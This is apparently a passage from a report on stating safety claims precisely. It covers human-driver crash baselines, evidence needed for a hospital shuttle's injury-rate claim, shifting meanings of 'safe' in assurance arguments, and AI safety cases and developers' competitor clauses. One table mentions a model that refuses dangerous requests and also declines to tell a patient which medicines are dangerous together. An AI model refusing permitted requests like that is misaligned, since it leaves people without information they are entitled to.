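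"Towed" can mean different things on the two sides of a comparison. In Jang's data, only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, and the other party's vehicle was towed in 159, although the automated vehicle was usually the one that was hit. Operators have a car towed if it cannot resume driving itself, even when the damage is slight. Comparing "tow-away crashes" would therefore make automated vehicles look worse than they are.

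A stricter baseline may not change the conclusion when the difference in safety is large. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study, published by Waymo, that covers 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall. Compared with people driving the latest cars, which have modern safety equipment, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent.

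None of these studies measures the UK's careful and competent driver. Teoh and colleagues point out that their baseline includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. Their ratio suggests that careful drivers would have to crash less than a third as often as the average to do better than Waymo. If they crash half as often as the average, Waymo would still crash about a third less often than they do. The comparison applies only to Waymo in the cities studied, and only to ordinary streets, because both methods leave out motorways. Other operators publish too little about their mileage for anyone to calculate their crash rates.

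A claim to be "safer than human drivers" needs to specify a date, because the human baseline will also change. The UK aims to reduce deaths and serious injuries on its roads by 65 per cent by 2035, compared with 2022 to 2024. If the minibuses' injury rate fell in proportion, from 2.0 to 0.7, shuttles that still caused 1.5 injury events would be more than twice as dangerous as the minibuses.

### Comparative claims about AI models

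Developers of general-purpose AI models often make comparative claims because they have no accepted rate of harm to aim for. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* observes that many AI systems are assessed as "no worse than baseline", where the baseline is a human or automated system that was never formally certified. Such a baseline would not qualify under the European rail rules, because its own risk has not been shown to be acceptable.

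One common form is a claim about marginal risk, which is the risk that a model adds to what people could already do with existing tools such as search engines, textbooks and other models. This comparison is sensible because withholding a model that explains how a common poison works protects almost nobody if library books explain the same thing. But the size of the marginal risk depends on which tools count as existing, and on whether the people using them are beginners or experts.

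Suppose 5 per cent of beginners could complete a dangerous task with the tools available at the start. A developer releases a model that raises this to 6 per cent, and truthfully claims that it adds no more than a fifth to the existing risk. Another developer then makes the same claim, but its baseline now includes the first model, so the rate rises to 7.2 per cent. After two more such releases it is 10.4 per cent. The risk has more than doubled, although all four claims were true. If every developer had compared its model with the original 5 per cent, the second release would have broken the one-fifth limit, at 44 per cent above the baseline.

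A claim that a model is "no worse than the previous model" is safer in this respect, at least if the developer means it strictly. If each model is no worse than the last on the same measure, the latest is no worse than the first. The risk can still grow if the developer accepts any model whose tests show no significant deterioration, because a test that detects only increases above 25 per cent will miss a 20 per cent increase in every new model. It can also grow with use. A model that gives two dangerous answers per million conversations gives 200 a month at 100 million monthly conversations and 800 at 400 million, even if each new version is exactly as safe per conversation as the last.

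### When competitors set the baseline

Some developers' safety policies allow for changes in response to competitors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI commits to first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

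Anthropic's clause concerns whether to stop development. The company had pledged to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that pledge in its February 2026 Responsible Scaling Policy. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The case for such clauses is that one company's restraint may achieve little. If a rival already offers an equally capable model with weak safeguards, people who want to misuse AI will use that one. The careful company loses customers, which leaves it with less money for safety research and less influence over regulators, while the least careful company takes the lead. Writing the clause down is also more honest than making a strict promise that the company would abandon under pressure. OpenAI's commitment to announce any adjustment would let outsiders object.

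That argument is strongest when the rival's model is a complete substitute. But a second poorly protected model may be easier to use, reach people the first one does not, or remain available after the first developer has fixed its safeguards. The company that wants to relax its rules also judges whether these differences matter.

These clauses can permit much weaker safeguards. Suppose a company's safeguards stop 99 per cent of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 90 per cent. If the company relaxes its own to 95 per cent, it can still truthfully claim to be more protective than its rival, but five times as many dangerous requests now succeed. If every developer adopted a clause that required it only to stay more protective than the weakest rival, the least careful company would set the minimum for all of them without having promised anything. OpenAI's separate check on overall risk is meant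 to prevent this, but if the company measures that risk against a world in which the rival's model is already available, the check is another marginal-risk claim with a shifted baseline.

A developer can avoid the problem by fixing the date of its baseline, for example by comparing every new model with the tools available on 1 January 2025. If a competitor's release later persuades it to accept more risk, it should withdraw or revise the original claim and say that it is going ahead because of competition. Regulators and the public could then debate whether that reason is good enough, instead of being told that the model is still as safe as the alternatives.

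## Turning "safe" into a claim that can be measured

The comparison between the shuttles and the minibuses assumed that the hospital knew every injury rate exactly. In practice, its team has only a trial of about 10,000 km. The team needs a top claim that driving records can support or refute, and needs to know how much driving that will take.

In CAE, the team makes a general claim measurable by a step called concretion. This step replaces the claim P(X), that system X has property P, with P1(X1), in which the property, the system or both are defined more tightly (Netkachova, Netkachov and Bloomfield, 2015, *Tool Support for Assurance Case Building Blocks*). Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014), in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, derived the CAE steps from an analysis of real cases.

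The replacement needs a side-claim, because the new claim P1(X1) might be true while the original claim P(X) is false. If the hospital replaces "acceptably safe" with a limit on injuries, the side-claim is that a service within the limit is acceptably safe. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) divide a similar side-claim into separate claims that the requirements are well defined, complete and valid. Someone who thinks the limit is too loose or leaves out a harm can challenge the side-claim without disputing any measurement.

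*Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls for every claim to be a "precise and meaningful" statement about the system and its environment. A claim can include a probability, and the paper's example is a chance of failure on demand below 1 in 10,000.

### Five rewritings of the shuttle claim

The team starts with "The shuttle service is acceptably safe" and settles one matter at a time.

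| Rewriting | What it settles | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "The shuttle service rarely injures anyone." | The harm | Passengers care about injuries, and staff can count them. Every event that hurts someone counts, including falls on board. |
| 2. "The shuttle service injures people no more often than the minibuses did." | The criterion | "Rarely" sets no limit, and patients already accepted the minibuses. |
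| 3. "The shuttle service causes no more than 2 injury events per million kilometres." | The number and unit | This was the minibuses' rate. A fixed number stays the same if someone later recalculates their record. |
| 4. "Shuttles running driving software 4.2 on the marked route cause, on average, no more than 2 injury events per million kilometres." | The system, the place and the kind of rate | Other software or another route could have a different rate. |
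| 5. "The hospital is 95 per cent confident that shuttles running driving software 4.2 on the marked route cause, on average, no more than 2 injury events per million kilometres." | The confidence | Nobody can observe an average rate directly, so readers need to know how strongly the evidence rules out a worse one. |

The words "on average" in the fourth version prevent an equivocation between the first year's record and the long-run rate. A single injury event would refute a claim about the first year's record but would be only weak evidence against a claim about the long-run rate.

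The rewritten claim covers less than "acceptably safe" did. It could be true even if every injury were serious or every victim were a wheelchair user, so the team still needs its separate limits on serious injuries and on the risk to each group, with evidence for each limit.

### How far must the shuttles drive?

Suppose that injury events happen independently of each other at a constant average rate of λ per kilometre. The probability of none in T kilometres is then e^(−λT), and it is lower still if the true rate is higher than λ. To claim that the rate is no higher than λ with confidence 1 − α, the team needs a record that a worse service would produce with a probability of at most α. After a record with no events, this means e^(−λT) ≤ α, which rearranges to:

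T ≥ ln(1/α) / λ

For 95 per cent confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is almost exactly 3, so the shuttles must cover three times the distance in which the limit allows one event. A limit of 2 events per million kilometres allows one every 500,000 km, which means they must drive 1.5 million km without hurting anyone.

If one injury occurs, the team needs the probability of at most one event, which is e^(−λT)(1 + λT). This falls to 5 per cent when λT is about 4.74.

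| Injury events seen | Distance needed | Years of shuttle service |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 million km | 3.4 |
| 1 | 2.4 million km | 5.4 |
| 2 | 3.1 million km | 7.2 |

The team must choose the distance in advance. Suppose it plans to drive 1.5 million km, sees one event, and decides to continue to 2.4 million km. A service running exactly at the limit now has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5 to 7.6 per cent. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) corrects a related mistake by changing the claim "Passed N tests" to "N successive failure-free demands and no other failures". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures along the way are ignored.

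Readers may also misunderstand the 95 per cent. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two meanings. In classical statistics, which the rule above uses, 95 per cent confidence means that a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record. In Bayesian statistics, it means that there is a 95 per cent probability that the system meets the limit, given the record and what people believed beforehand. A hospital board will probably assume the second meaning, so the claim should state which one the team used.

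The rule also makes it hard for systems that are only slightly better than their limit to pass. If the shuttles' true rate is 1.5 events per million kilometres, as in the comparison with the minibuses, they meet the limit of 2 but have only an 11 per cent chance of driving 1.5 million km without an event. They would have to drive about 44 million km, which would take a century, to have an 80 per cent chance of proving that they meet the limit. Shuttles with a rate of 0.2 would have a 74 per cent chance of passing the 1.5 million km test.

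The best-known calculation of this kind is about self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, Kalra and Paddock calculated that autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate was no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries, although vehicles that never failed could be shown to match human injury and crash rates within a few million miles.

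One objection is that a larger fleet would finish much sooner. On a mailing list for safety engineers, a correspondent pointed out that 100,000 vehicles, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025) replied there, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that Kalra and Paddock were asking how anyone could justify allowing mass operation in the first place, not whether a fleet already on the roads has proved safe enough. Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles are nearly the RAND distance, but its robotaxis drove most of them as a public service, after Waymo had decided that they were safe enough, and Waymo changed their software along the way.

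### Failures on demand

Some safety functions are needed only in certain situations. A shuttle's emergency stop, for example, is needed when a person steps into the shuttle's path, so the team can measure failures per demand instead of per kilometre. If the chance of failure is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95 per cent confidence that p is no more than one in a thousand, the team needs 2,995 demands without a failure. If one demand fails, the team needs about 4,740 in total.

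The team can stage these demands. If it pushes a dummy into a shuttle's path every five minutes for 12 hours a day, it will finish in three weeks. If people step out dangerously once every 1,000 km, a failure rate of one in a thousand would cause one injury event per million kilometres, half the limit. But this figure covers only one kind of injury, and it depends on the estimate of how often people step out. The staged demands must also match the mix that the shuttles will meet in service. Three thousand tests with an adult dummy walking at a steady pace would be weak evidence of how a shuttle responds to a child who runs out from behind a van.

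Failures are harder to count during real journeys. If a shuttle brakes and nobody is hurt, the braking may or may not have been necessary. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) explain that analysts then have to use a model to reconstruct what would have happened without it. They also examined records that show when software failed but not how. For an emergency stop, such a record would not distinguish a missed pedestrian from needless braking. They found that assessors who try to use these records cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

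### When the evidence is out of reach

The hospital cannot drive for 3.4 years before deciding whether to open the service, but it can claim less. After one year without an injury event, it could claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than 6.8 per million kilometres, or with 58 per cent confidence that it is no higher than the original limit of 2. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses a lower confidence level, 50 per cent, for vehicle components. Both claims are correct, and the board should see both before it decides.

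Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only the miles driven. Strigini considers this unrealistic, because any developer would take precautions that justify some confidence before the driving starts. To include that confidence, an ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete "prior", a probability for every possible rate, and few engineers can justify one. In conservative Bayesian inference, engineers state only one or two beliefs that they can defend, and the method uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with them.

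Suppose the shuttles' designers aimed for a rate of 0.2 injury events per million kilometres, a tenth of the limit. Let θ be the team's confidence, before any driving, that they succeeded. Zhao and colleagues prove what the worst case looks like. If the shuttles meet the goal, they only just meet it, and if they miss it, their rate is barely above the limit. A much higher rate would be less troublesome, because it would soon injure somebody and reveal itself. With ε for the goal and λ for the limit, the confidence after T kilometres without an event is at least:

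θe^(−εT) / (θe^(−εT) + (1 − θ)e^(−λT))

| Confidence in the goal before driving | Distance without an event for 95 per cent confidence in the limit | Years of shuttle service |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 0.42 million km | 0.9 |
| 50 per cent | 1.64 million km | 3.7 |
| 10 per cent | 2.86 million km | 6.5 |

In the RAND example, Zhao and colleagues found that the required mileage fell from 275 million miles to 69 million for a team that was 90 per cent confident that its cars were 100 times safer than human drivers. It rose to 476 million for a team that was 10 per cent confident. If deaths occur, the conservative method can require more than ten times as many miles as the classical one. No amount of safe driving would justify claiming a lower death rate than the original goal, because the team's stated beliefs don't cover lower rates.

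The table also shows how much the required driving depends on the team's initial confidence. A team that was already 95 per cent confident in the goal would not need to drive at all. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the initial figure on how often similar systems, developed and checked in a similar way, turned out to be free of safety faults. Simple safety systems, such as one that stops the vehicle, are easier to check than software that has learned to drive. Even thorough assessments can be badly wrong, though. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples.

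Changing the software or the route weakens the evidence again. Zhao and colleagues imagine a car that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death and then moves to another. If its maker is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, no further test is needed. If the maker is 99 per cent sure, the car must drive about 19 million more miles, and if the maker is 80 per cent sure, about 170 million. The same figures apply to a new version of the software. If the hospital plans to update the shuttles every few months, it has to defend its confidence that each update makes them no less safe.

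The hospital can also limit its claim to a shorter period and open in stages. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes expanding a new system gradually, so that the risk stays acceptable while each period of safe operation supports the next expansion. Suppose the hospital runs two shuttles for a month, covering 7,300 km, and is 90 per cent confident of meeting its goal of 0.2. On the most pessimistic assumption about the other 10 per cent, the chance of a month without an injury is about 90 per cent. If nobody is injured that month, the worst-case chance of a second month without an injury is 97 per cent with two shuttles but 93 per cent with all ten, because a moderately dangerous design may get through 7,300 km by luck but is more likely to hurt someone in the next 36,500.

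These figures are chances of an injury-free month, not confidence levels for a rate. The two measures need separate worst-case priors because, as Zhao and colleagues warn, the most pessimistic prior for one measure can be too optimistic for another. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst cases for the chance that software will run without failure in future.

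Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, observe that traditional safety engineering expects the first unit sold to be safe enough for mass production. For self-driving cars, they would accept deployment when the expected level of safety is acceptable but uncertain, provided that feedback from the road quickly reduces the uncertainty. If the hospital opens its shuttle service in stages, early passengers bear the risk that the expected level is wrong, while later passengers get most of the benefit. The hospital should therefore tell patients in the first month that its claim covers two shuttles for one month, and that the hospital has not yet shown that the full service meets its limit.

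### Precise claims that mislead

A number can make a claim look better supported than it is. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives the example of the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster, before which engineers had serious concerns about how the O-ring seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty. Leaving out numbers can be just as harmful. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, different readings of the phrase "fair chance" contributed to a strategic failure.

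A reviewer can usually expose false precision by working out how much evidence the number would need. To claim 0.04 injury events per million kilometres with 95 per cent confidence from driving alone, the hospital would need 171 years of shuttle driving without an injury. Its 10,000 km trial supports an upper limit no lower than about 300 per million kilometres, even if nobody was hurt. The team can repair the claim by giving the figure that its records support, then stating separately how much of any better figure comes from prior confidence and why that confidence is justified. It can also weaken the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a team that is 90 per cent confident that a system reaches one safety integrity level, and might be 99 per cent confident in the weaker claim that it exceeds the level below.

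A claim can also be exact and well supported but too narrow to help with the decision. Suppose an attendant rode on every shuttle during the trial and caught several passengers as they stumbled. The team writes that the shuttles cause no more than 300 injury events per million kilometres "with an attendant on board", but the hospital intends to keep its attendants at the stops. A reviewer who asks what decision the claim is for will notice the mismatch. The hospital can put attendants on the shuttles, run another trial without them, or find evidence for a side-claim that their absence makes no difference. Deleting "with an attendant on board" from the claim would not fix the mismatch. AI developers can narrow a claim in the same way, for instance by limiting it to the prompts they happened to test.

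Sometimes authors replace the risk with something easier to measure, and a popular choice is the rate of disengagements, when a human takes over from an automated vehicle. Zhao and colleagues think the trend in this rate can help developers plan their testing, but that extrapolating it is not a sound basis for safety claims. If the hospital's remote supervisors took over ten times per 1,000 km in the first month and twice in the sixth, the shuttles may have improved, but the supervisors may instead have grown bored, or a manager may have told them to intervene less.

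A reviewer can check for this problem by asking whether someone could improve the figure without making anybody safer. Assurance 2.0 also has a more formal test, which divides the probability of the evidence if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. If a drop in interventions is equally probable either way, the ratio is 1 and the evidence has no weight. To repair the argument, the team should keep the claim about injuries and add a separate claim limited to what it measured. It then has to justify the step between them, for example with records showing that shuttles with fewer interventions also injured fewer people. Without such evidence, the number of interventions can still help the hospital manage its staff, but it does not support the top claim.

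## Checking that "safe" keeps one meaning through the argument

The hospital's top claim now limits injuries to 2 events per million kilometres. Software engineers, test drivers and suppliers will write other parts of the safety case beneath it, and they may use "safe" to mean something else. The word can have at least six senses in one argument.

| What "safe" means | Example from the shuttle case | How people can still get hurt |
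|---|---|---|
| No harm can occur | "It is safe to touch the doors as they close." | The claim covers only the doors |
| Risk is below a limit | "The service is safe, with no more than 2 injury events per million kilometres." | Some injuries fall within the limit |
| The team has mitigated the hazards it identified | "The ramps are safe." | The team missed a hazard |
| The developers followed a set process | "The braking software is safe to level C." | They worked carefully from a wrong specification |
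| The system behaved well in tests | "The shuttles drove safely throughout the trial." | The trial was short and the weather was dry |
| The system has entered its "safe state" | "After the fault, the shuttle was in its safe state." | It stopped in a bad place |

Each of these uses is normal in engineering, and a claim in one sense often supports a claim in another. Careful development, for example, makes dangerous faults less likely. But the author has to argue for the step from one claim to the other. When both claims contain the word "safe", the step looks like repetition, and a reviewer may not notice that it needs an argument.

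### The substitution test

A reviewer can find these changes of meaning by replacing each "safe" with the definition that applies at that point, then checking whether each claim still follows from the one below it. The part of the shuttle case that deals with faults, such as a failed sensor, has four levels.

| Level | Claim | Local definition of "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shuttle service is safe. | The risk of harm to anyone on campus, including patients whose treatment the shuttles delay, is below the hospital's limit |
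| 2 | The shuttles are safe when a fault occurs. | The team has mitigated every fault hazard on its list |
| 3 | A shuttle with a fault always enters its safe state. | The shuttle is stationary with its brakes on |
| 4 | In 200 staged faults, the shuttles stopped safely. | Each shuttle halted within ten metres and hit nothing |

The original wording sounds convincing when read from the bottom up. The shuttles stop safely, so they reach their safe state, so they are safe when a fault occurs. Together with a similar argument about ordinary driving, this seems to show that the service is safe.

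After the substitution, the step from level 4 to level 3 becomes "In 200 staged faults, each shuttle halted within ten metres and hit nothing, so a shuttle with a fault always ends up stationary with its brakes on." The two definitions describe nearly the same event, so the meaning of "safe" has hardly shifted. But "always" is too strong, because 200 successes in a row show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the shuttles fail to stop in at most 1.5 per cent of faults.

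The step from level 3 to level 2 depends on the team's list of fault hazards. Suppose it contains three: a faulty shuttle could run someone over, hit another vehicle or leave the road. A stationary shuttle can do none of these, so the inference holds.

The step from level 2 to level 1 fails. It now reads: "The team has mitigated every fault hazard on its list, so the risk of harm to anyone on campus, including patients whose treatment the shuttles delay, is below the hospital's limit." Suppose a shuttle loses a sensor outside the emergency department and stops in the ambulance bay. It is in its safe state, has hit nothing and poses none of the listed hazards, but it is preventing an ambulance from unloading its patient.

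The test shows a gap, but the team has to estimate how much it matters. If a fault stops a shuttle once every 2,000 km, the fleet will have 219 stops a year. If one in 20 of these blocks the bay for 20 minutes, and an ambulance arrives every 20 minutes on average, the shuttles will delay about 11 ambulances a year. If one delay in ten harms a patient, that is 1.1 harmful events a year. The limit of 2 per million kilometres allows 0.88 a year, so these stops alone would exceed it.

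The team can add the hazard "a stationary shuttle blocks emergency access" to its list and then address it, perhaps by having remote staff move the shuttle within two minutes. It should also rename the safe state the "stopped state", so that readers don't infer that patients are out of danger whenever the shuttle is in it.

Robotaxis have caused the same problem on public roads. Koopman and Widen cite 74 incidents reported by the San Francisco Fire Department, including some in which vehicles stopped in the way of emergency crews. The count does not show how often such a stop harms anyone. Waymo assesses improper stops and stranded vehicles under a separate criterion from collisions, so a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine cannot pass every criterion just by avoiding collisions.

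As with the factory press, the top-level definition has to come from outside the argument. If level 1 meant only that the team has mitigated the listed hazards, the last step would pass the test even though the ambulance would still be waiting.

### Can software run the test?

Several researchers, including Yuan and colleagues, have proposed checking safety arguments in formal logic. Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* shows why such a check would miss a change of meaning. Given the premises that Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are adjacent to rivers, a program correctly deduces that Desert Bank is adjacent to a river, although Desert Bank is a financial institution. Someone who knows what "bank" refers to can find the mistake by substitution, because "financial institutions are adjacent to rivers" is obviously false. The program can't do this because it processes only the form of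 the argument.

Likewise, if an engineer entered the rule "anything in a safe state is safe", a proof checker would certify the shuttle in the ambulance bay as safe.

Graydon reviewed 20 papers on formal assurance arguments and found that none gave substantial evidence of a benefit. Graydon also classes the ten language faults that Greenwell and colleagues found as ambiguity, which can remain when an argument is translated into symbols.

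Rushby, who wrote two of the papers, makes the more modest argument that if software checks the logic, experts can spend their time on questions that need judgement, such as whether a word has kept its meaning. Rushby presents this as a hypothesis to test, and Graydon agrees that experiments should settle it. Formalising might also help indirectly, because an engineer who has to choose a symbol for "safe" at each of the four levels may notice that the same symbol won't work for all of them.

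### Definitions in context elements

In GSN, authors can keep a definition constant by attaching a context element to the top goal, such as "'Safe' means that the risk of harm to anyone on campus is below the hospital's limit". According to SCSC, nothing in the argument underneath should contradict this definition. A reviewer can therefore object to "safe state" at level 3, because a stationary shuttle does not necessarily meet the definition.

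But authors have to follow this rule themselves. Software can enforce GSN's rule that a goal may not support itself by tracing the arrows, but this cannot show that a test engineer three levels down has used "safe" in a different sense. A context element can also refer to a document instead of stating a definition. If it only cites the hospital's risk policy, and the policy uses "safe" in two senses, the reader still has to guess which one is meant.

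Borrowed goals are harder to check. Authors can divide a large GSN argument into modules and support a claim in one with a goal from another, called an "away goal". Suppose the shuttle's manufacturer has a module with the goal "The emergency stop is safe". Its context elements define "safe" as "the shuttle stops before it hits an obstacle, and no passenger leaves their seat", and state that all passengers wear seat belts. The hospital's team borrows the goal to support its own claim about passengers, some of whom stand.

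By borrowing the goal, the team asserts that the two contexts are consistent, but the notation does not check this. The hospital's diagram may show only "The emergency stop is safe", while the definition and the condition about seat belts remain in the manufacturer's module. If the manufacturer later changes them, the hospital's diagram will look the same. SCSC acknowledges that using GSN does not establish that an argument is true, and leaves readers to judge whether the evidence supports the claim.

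Replacing "safe" with its definition also works across modules. The borrowed step becomes "Passengers with seat belts stay in their seats, so the risk to standing passengers is below the limit", which is plainly wrong. The team should copy the manufacturer's definition and conditions next to the borrowed goal, then resolve each difference from its own. Here, it could test the emergency stop with weighted dummies standing in the aisle, or require everyone to sit.

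### Safe in fact, or safe as far as anyone knew?

A team that keeps to one definition may still have to decide whether "safe" depends on what people knew at the time. UK Supreme Court judges disagreed about this in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011).

Mrs Baker started work at a knitting factory in Nottinghamshire in 1971, when she was 15. Until 1989, she worked in noise that averaged about 85 decibels over an eight-hour day, which slightly damaged her hearing. A government code of practice from 1972 set a limit of 90 decibels, but warned that this might not remove all risk. The Factories Act 1961 required every workplace to be "made and kept safe" so far as was reasonably practicable.

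The trial judge dismissed her claim because her employers had followed the code. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in 2009, holding that what is objectively safe cannot change with time. It awarded her two-thirds of £5,000 for the years from 1978, and the employers appealed.

Three of the five justices sided with the employers. Lord Mance held that judges must assess safety by the knowledge and standards of the time, because otherwise they would apply the standards current when the case reached court. He added that one person's injury does not by itself prove that a workplace was unsafe. Lord Dyson pointed out that "safe" is the opposite of "dangerous", and that courts had long held machinery to be dangerous only if the danger was reasonably foreseeable. Because breaking the Act was also a crime, he thought it unreasonable to prosecute employers over dangers they could not have known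 about. Lord Saville thought that the opposing view relied too much on hindsight.

Lord Kerr, dissenting, argued that an unsafe place does not become safe because people believe it is, however good their reasons. He thought the employer's knowledge mattered at the next stage, when the court asks which precautions were reasonably practicable, since nobody can reasonably guard against an unknown risk. Lord Clarke agreed. He read the Act as requiring a result, and noted that employers are better placed than their staff to investigate risks and insure against them.

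Lords Kerr and Clarke accepted that a safe workplace need not be free of every conceivable risk, but they disagreed with the majority about whether to judge the risk by what people knew at the time or by what they know now. They also disagreed on the facts, because both thought that published information should have led employers to provide ear protection from the late 1970s. Lord Clarke would have held the employers liable under either meaning of "safe".

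Mrs Baker lost her award, but the majority held that two better-informed companies in the case were potentially liable from 1985, five years earlier than average employers. On their reading, a factory with the same noise level in 1986 could be unsafe if one of those companies ran it but safe if an average employer did.

The case also shows how easily "within the limit" can be taken to mean "harmless". A noise consultant testified that he had advised companies on complying with the law and the code, and agreed that avoiding foreseeable risk to their workers was a different question. Lord Kerr thought the employers should have asked about the risk. One of the companies had a 1977 insurance paper that described 90 decibels as "a ceiling rather than a safe level".

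The hospital could face the same question if, two years after the shuttles start running, engineers discover that the sensors miss people in a certain type of low wheelchair, and nobody could have known this beforehand. The claim that the shuttles were safe on opening day could still be true on the majority's approach. It would be false on the dissenters' approach, although the hospital might have a good defence.

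The majority's meaning may be fairer for deciding who should pay, but it is a poor choice for a top claim. Under it, facts that nobody could have known on opening day could never refute the claim, however many people the shuttles injured. The team's limit on the actual injury rate avoids this problem. A separate claim can state that the team used the knowledge available when it designed the service, since one claim may be true and the other false.

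### What "safety" means in AI

People who work on AI use "safety" in several further senses, and a model can be safe in one but not in another.

| What "safe" means | What is true of the model | How harm can still follow |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | It pursues the goals that its developers or users intend | A user intends harm, or the model makes a mistake |
| Refuses | It declines dangerous requests | It also declines to tell a patient which medicines are dangerous together |
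| Lacks a capability | It cannot help someone to carry out a named harm, such as making a biological weapon | It gives a patient the wrong dose |
| Poses a low risk of harm | People who use it in a stated setting rarely come to harm | Someone uses it in another setting |

Suppose the hospital adds a chatbot to its shuttle app to give patients directions, and the supplier reports that the underlying model is safe because it refused 98 per cent of dangerous requests in a test. If the hospital's team cites this in its safety case, substituting each meaning of "safe" into the argument gives "the model refused 98 per cent of dangerous requests, so patients who follow its directions face a low risk of harm". The refusal rate doesn't show whether the chatbot will send a wheelchair user to a stop without a ramp.

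*On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI", which is close to the older engineering definitions. Because the definition refers to use, safety is a property of the whole system in its setting, including the people who work with it, and nobody could establish it from the model alone. But "harm" can still change meaning within an argument. Safety engineers traditionally meant physical injury, and later added damage to property, psychological health and the environment. Some writers on AI also include discrimination, misinformation and threats to democracy. Habli thinks these matter whether or not they count as safety, but anyone claiming that a system is safe should make clear which harms they mean.

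According to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the phrase "safety case" has also acquired a second meaning. In aviation or nuclear engineering, a safety case follows a system from early development until it goes out of service, and the system is safe because people made careful decisions throughout. In much of the writing on advanced AI, a model counts as safe to deploy because its developer looked for dangerous behaviour at the end of development and found none. They point out that aerospace engineers do not call an aircraft safe merely because it didn't crash in tests.

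Proponents often recommend safety cases for AI because other safety-critical industries already use them. Feakins and colleagues reply that this record is irrelevant if none of the older techniques carry over to AI. Replacing "safety cases" with what the term means in each field shows the same problem: "Arguments that follow a system through its whole life have helped the nuclear industry, so arguments based on tests before release will help AI developers."

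In one published template, the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. If that evidence consists of test results, the safety case goes straight from "the system behaved well in tests" to "no harm can occur".

Developers could reply in several ways. A narrower meaning is not an equivocation if the author states it, and Clymer and colleagues, whose framework is one of the main targets, say they focus on deployment decisions. Safety engineers also use "safe" in many senses, as the shuttle case shows. The most substantial reply is that aircraft designers know which design decisions prevent crashes, whereas AI developers know much less about which training decisions prevent dangerous abilities, so tests of the finished model may be their best evidence.

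Feakins and colleagues accept that AI is new and that existing test methods could form an important part of safety evaluation. But they argue that developers can also act earlier, for example by changing how they train a model to limit what it can contribute to chemical or biological weapons. They work at the University of York, where GSN originated, so they are defending the vocabulary of their own field. But their objection to relying on final tests doesn't depend on whose vocabulary is used, because a test may fail to bring out a model's dangerous ability.

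Defining "safe" narrowly once may not be enough, because a regulator used to nuclear safety cases may assume that an AI safety case has the same scope. A developer whose evidence comes only from final tests can avoid this confusion by writing "in these tests, the model did not complete any of the attacks" instead of "the model is safe", and then arguing separately that the model poses a low risk of harm to its users.

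## Asking what evidence would refute the claim

Suppose the hospital buys the better sensors and claims that its shuttles will cause at most 0.001 fatal accidents a year, or one in a thousand years. In the second year, a shuttle kills a visitor. How strongly the death counts against the claim depends on what the hospital meant by it.

Suppose a hospital service has a fatal accident within two years. If the hospital had claimed that no harm would occur, the claim is false. If it had claimed that fatal accidents would occur at a rate of no more than 0.001 a year, the probability of at least one in two years would be at most 1 − e^(−0.002), or about 0.2 per cent, so the accident is strong evidence against the claim. But if it had claimed only that the service was "acceptably safe", the accident does not refute the claim, because the hospital can reply that this was the rare accident it had accepted.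 Boeing could likewise go on calling the 737 MAX safe after the first of its two fatal crashes.

The probability that the claim is true depends not only on the 0.2 per cent but also on the alternatives and the team's prior confidence. If the only realistic alternative was a rate of 0.05 a year, the chance of a fatal accident in two years at that rate would have been 9.5 per cent, about 48 times the chance under the claim. A team that had been 95 per cent sure of its claim should now be less than 30 per cent sure.

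Two years without a death would have given the team much weaker evidence, because even at a rate of 0.05 deaths a year the shuttles would have a 90 per cent chance of going that long without one.

### A rule for giving up a probabilistic claim

A statistician could object that the death does not strictly refute the claim either. Shuttles with a true rate of 0.001 a year could kill three people in a week, though this is very unlikely, so any record is compatible with any rate above zero. On this view, numerical claims about risk are no more falsifiable than "acceptably safe".

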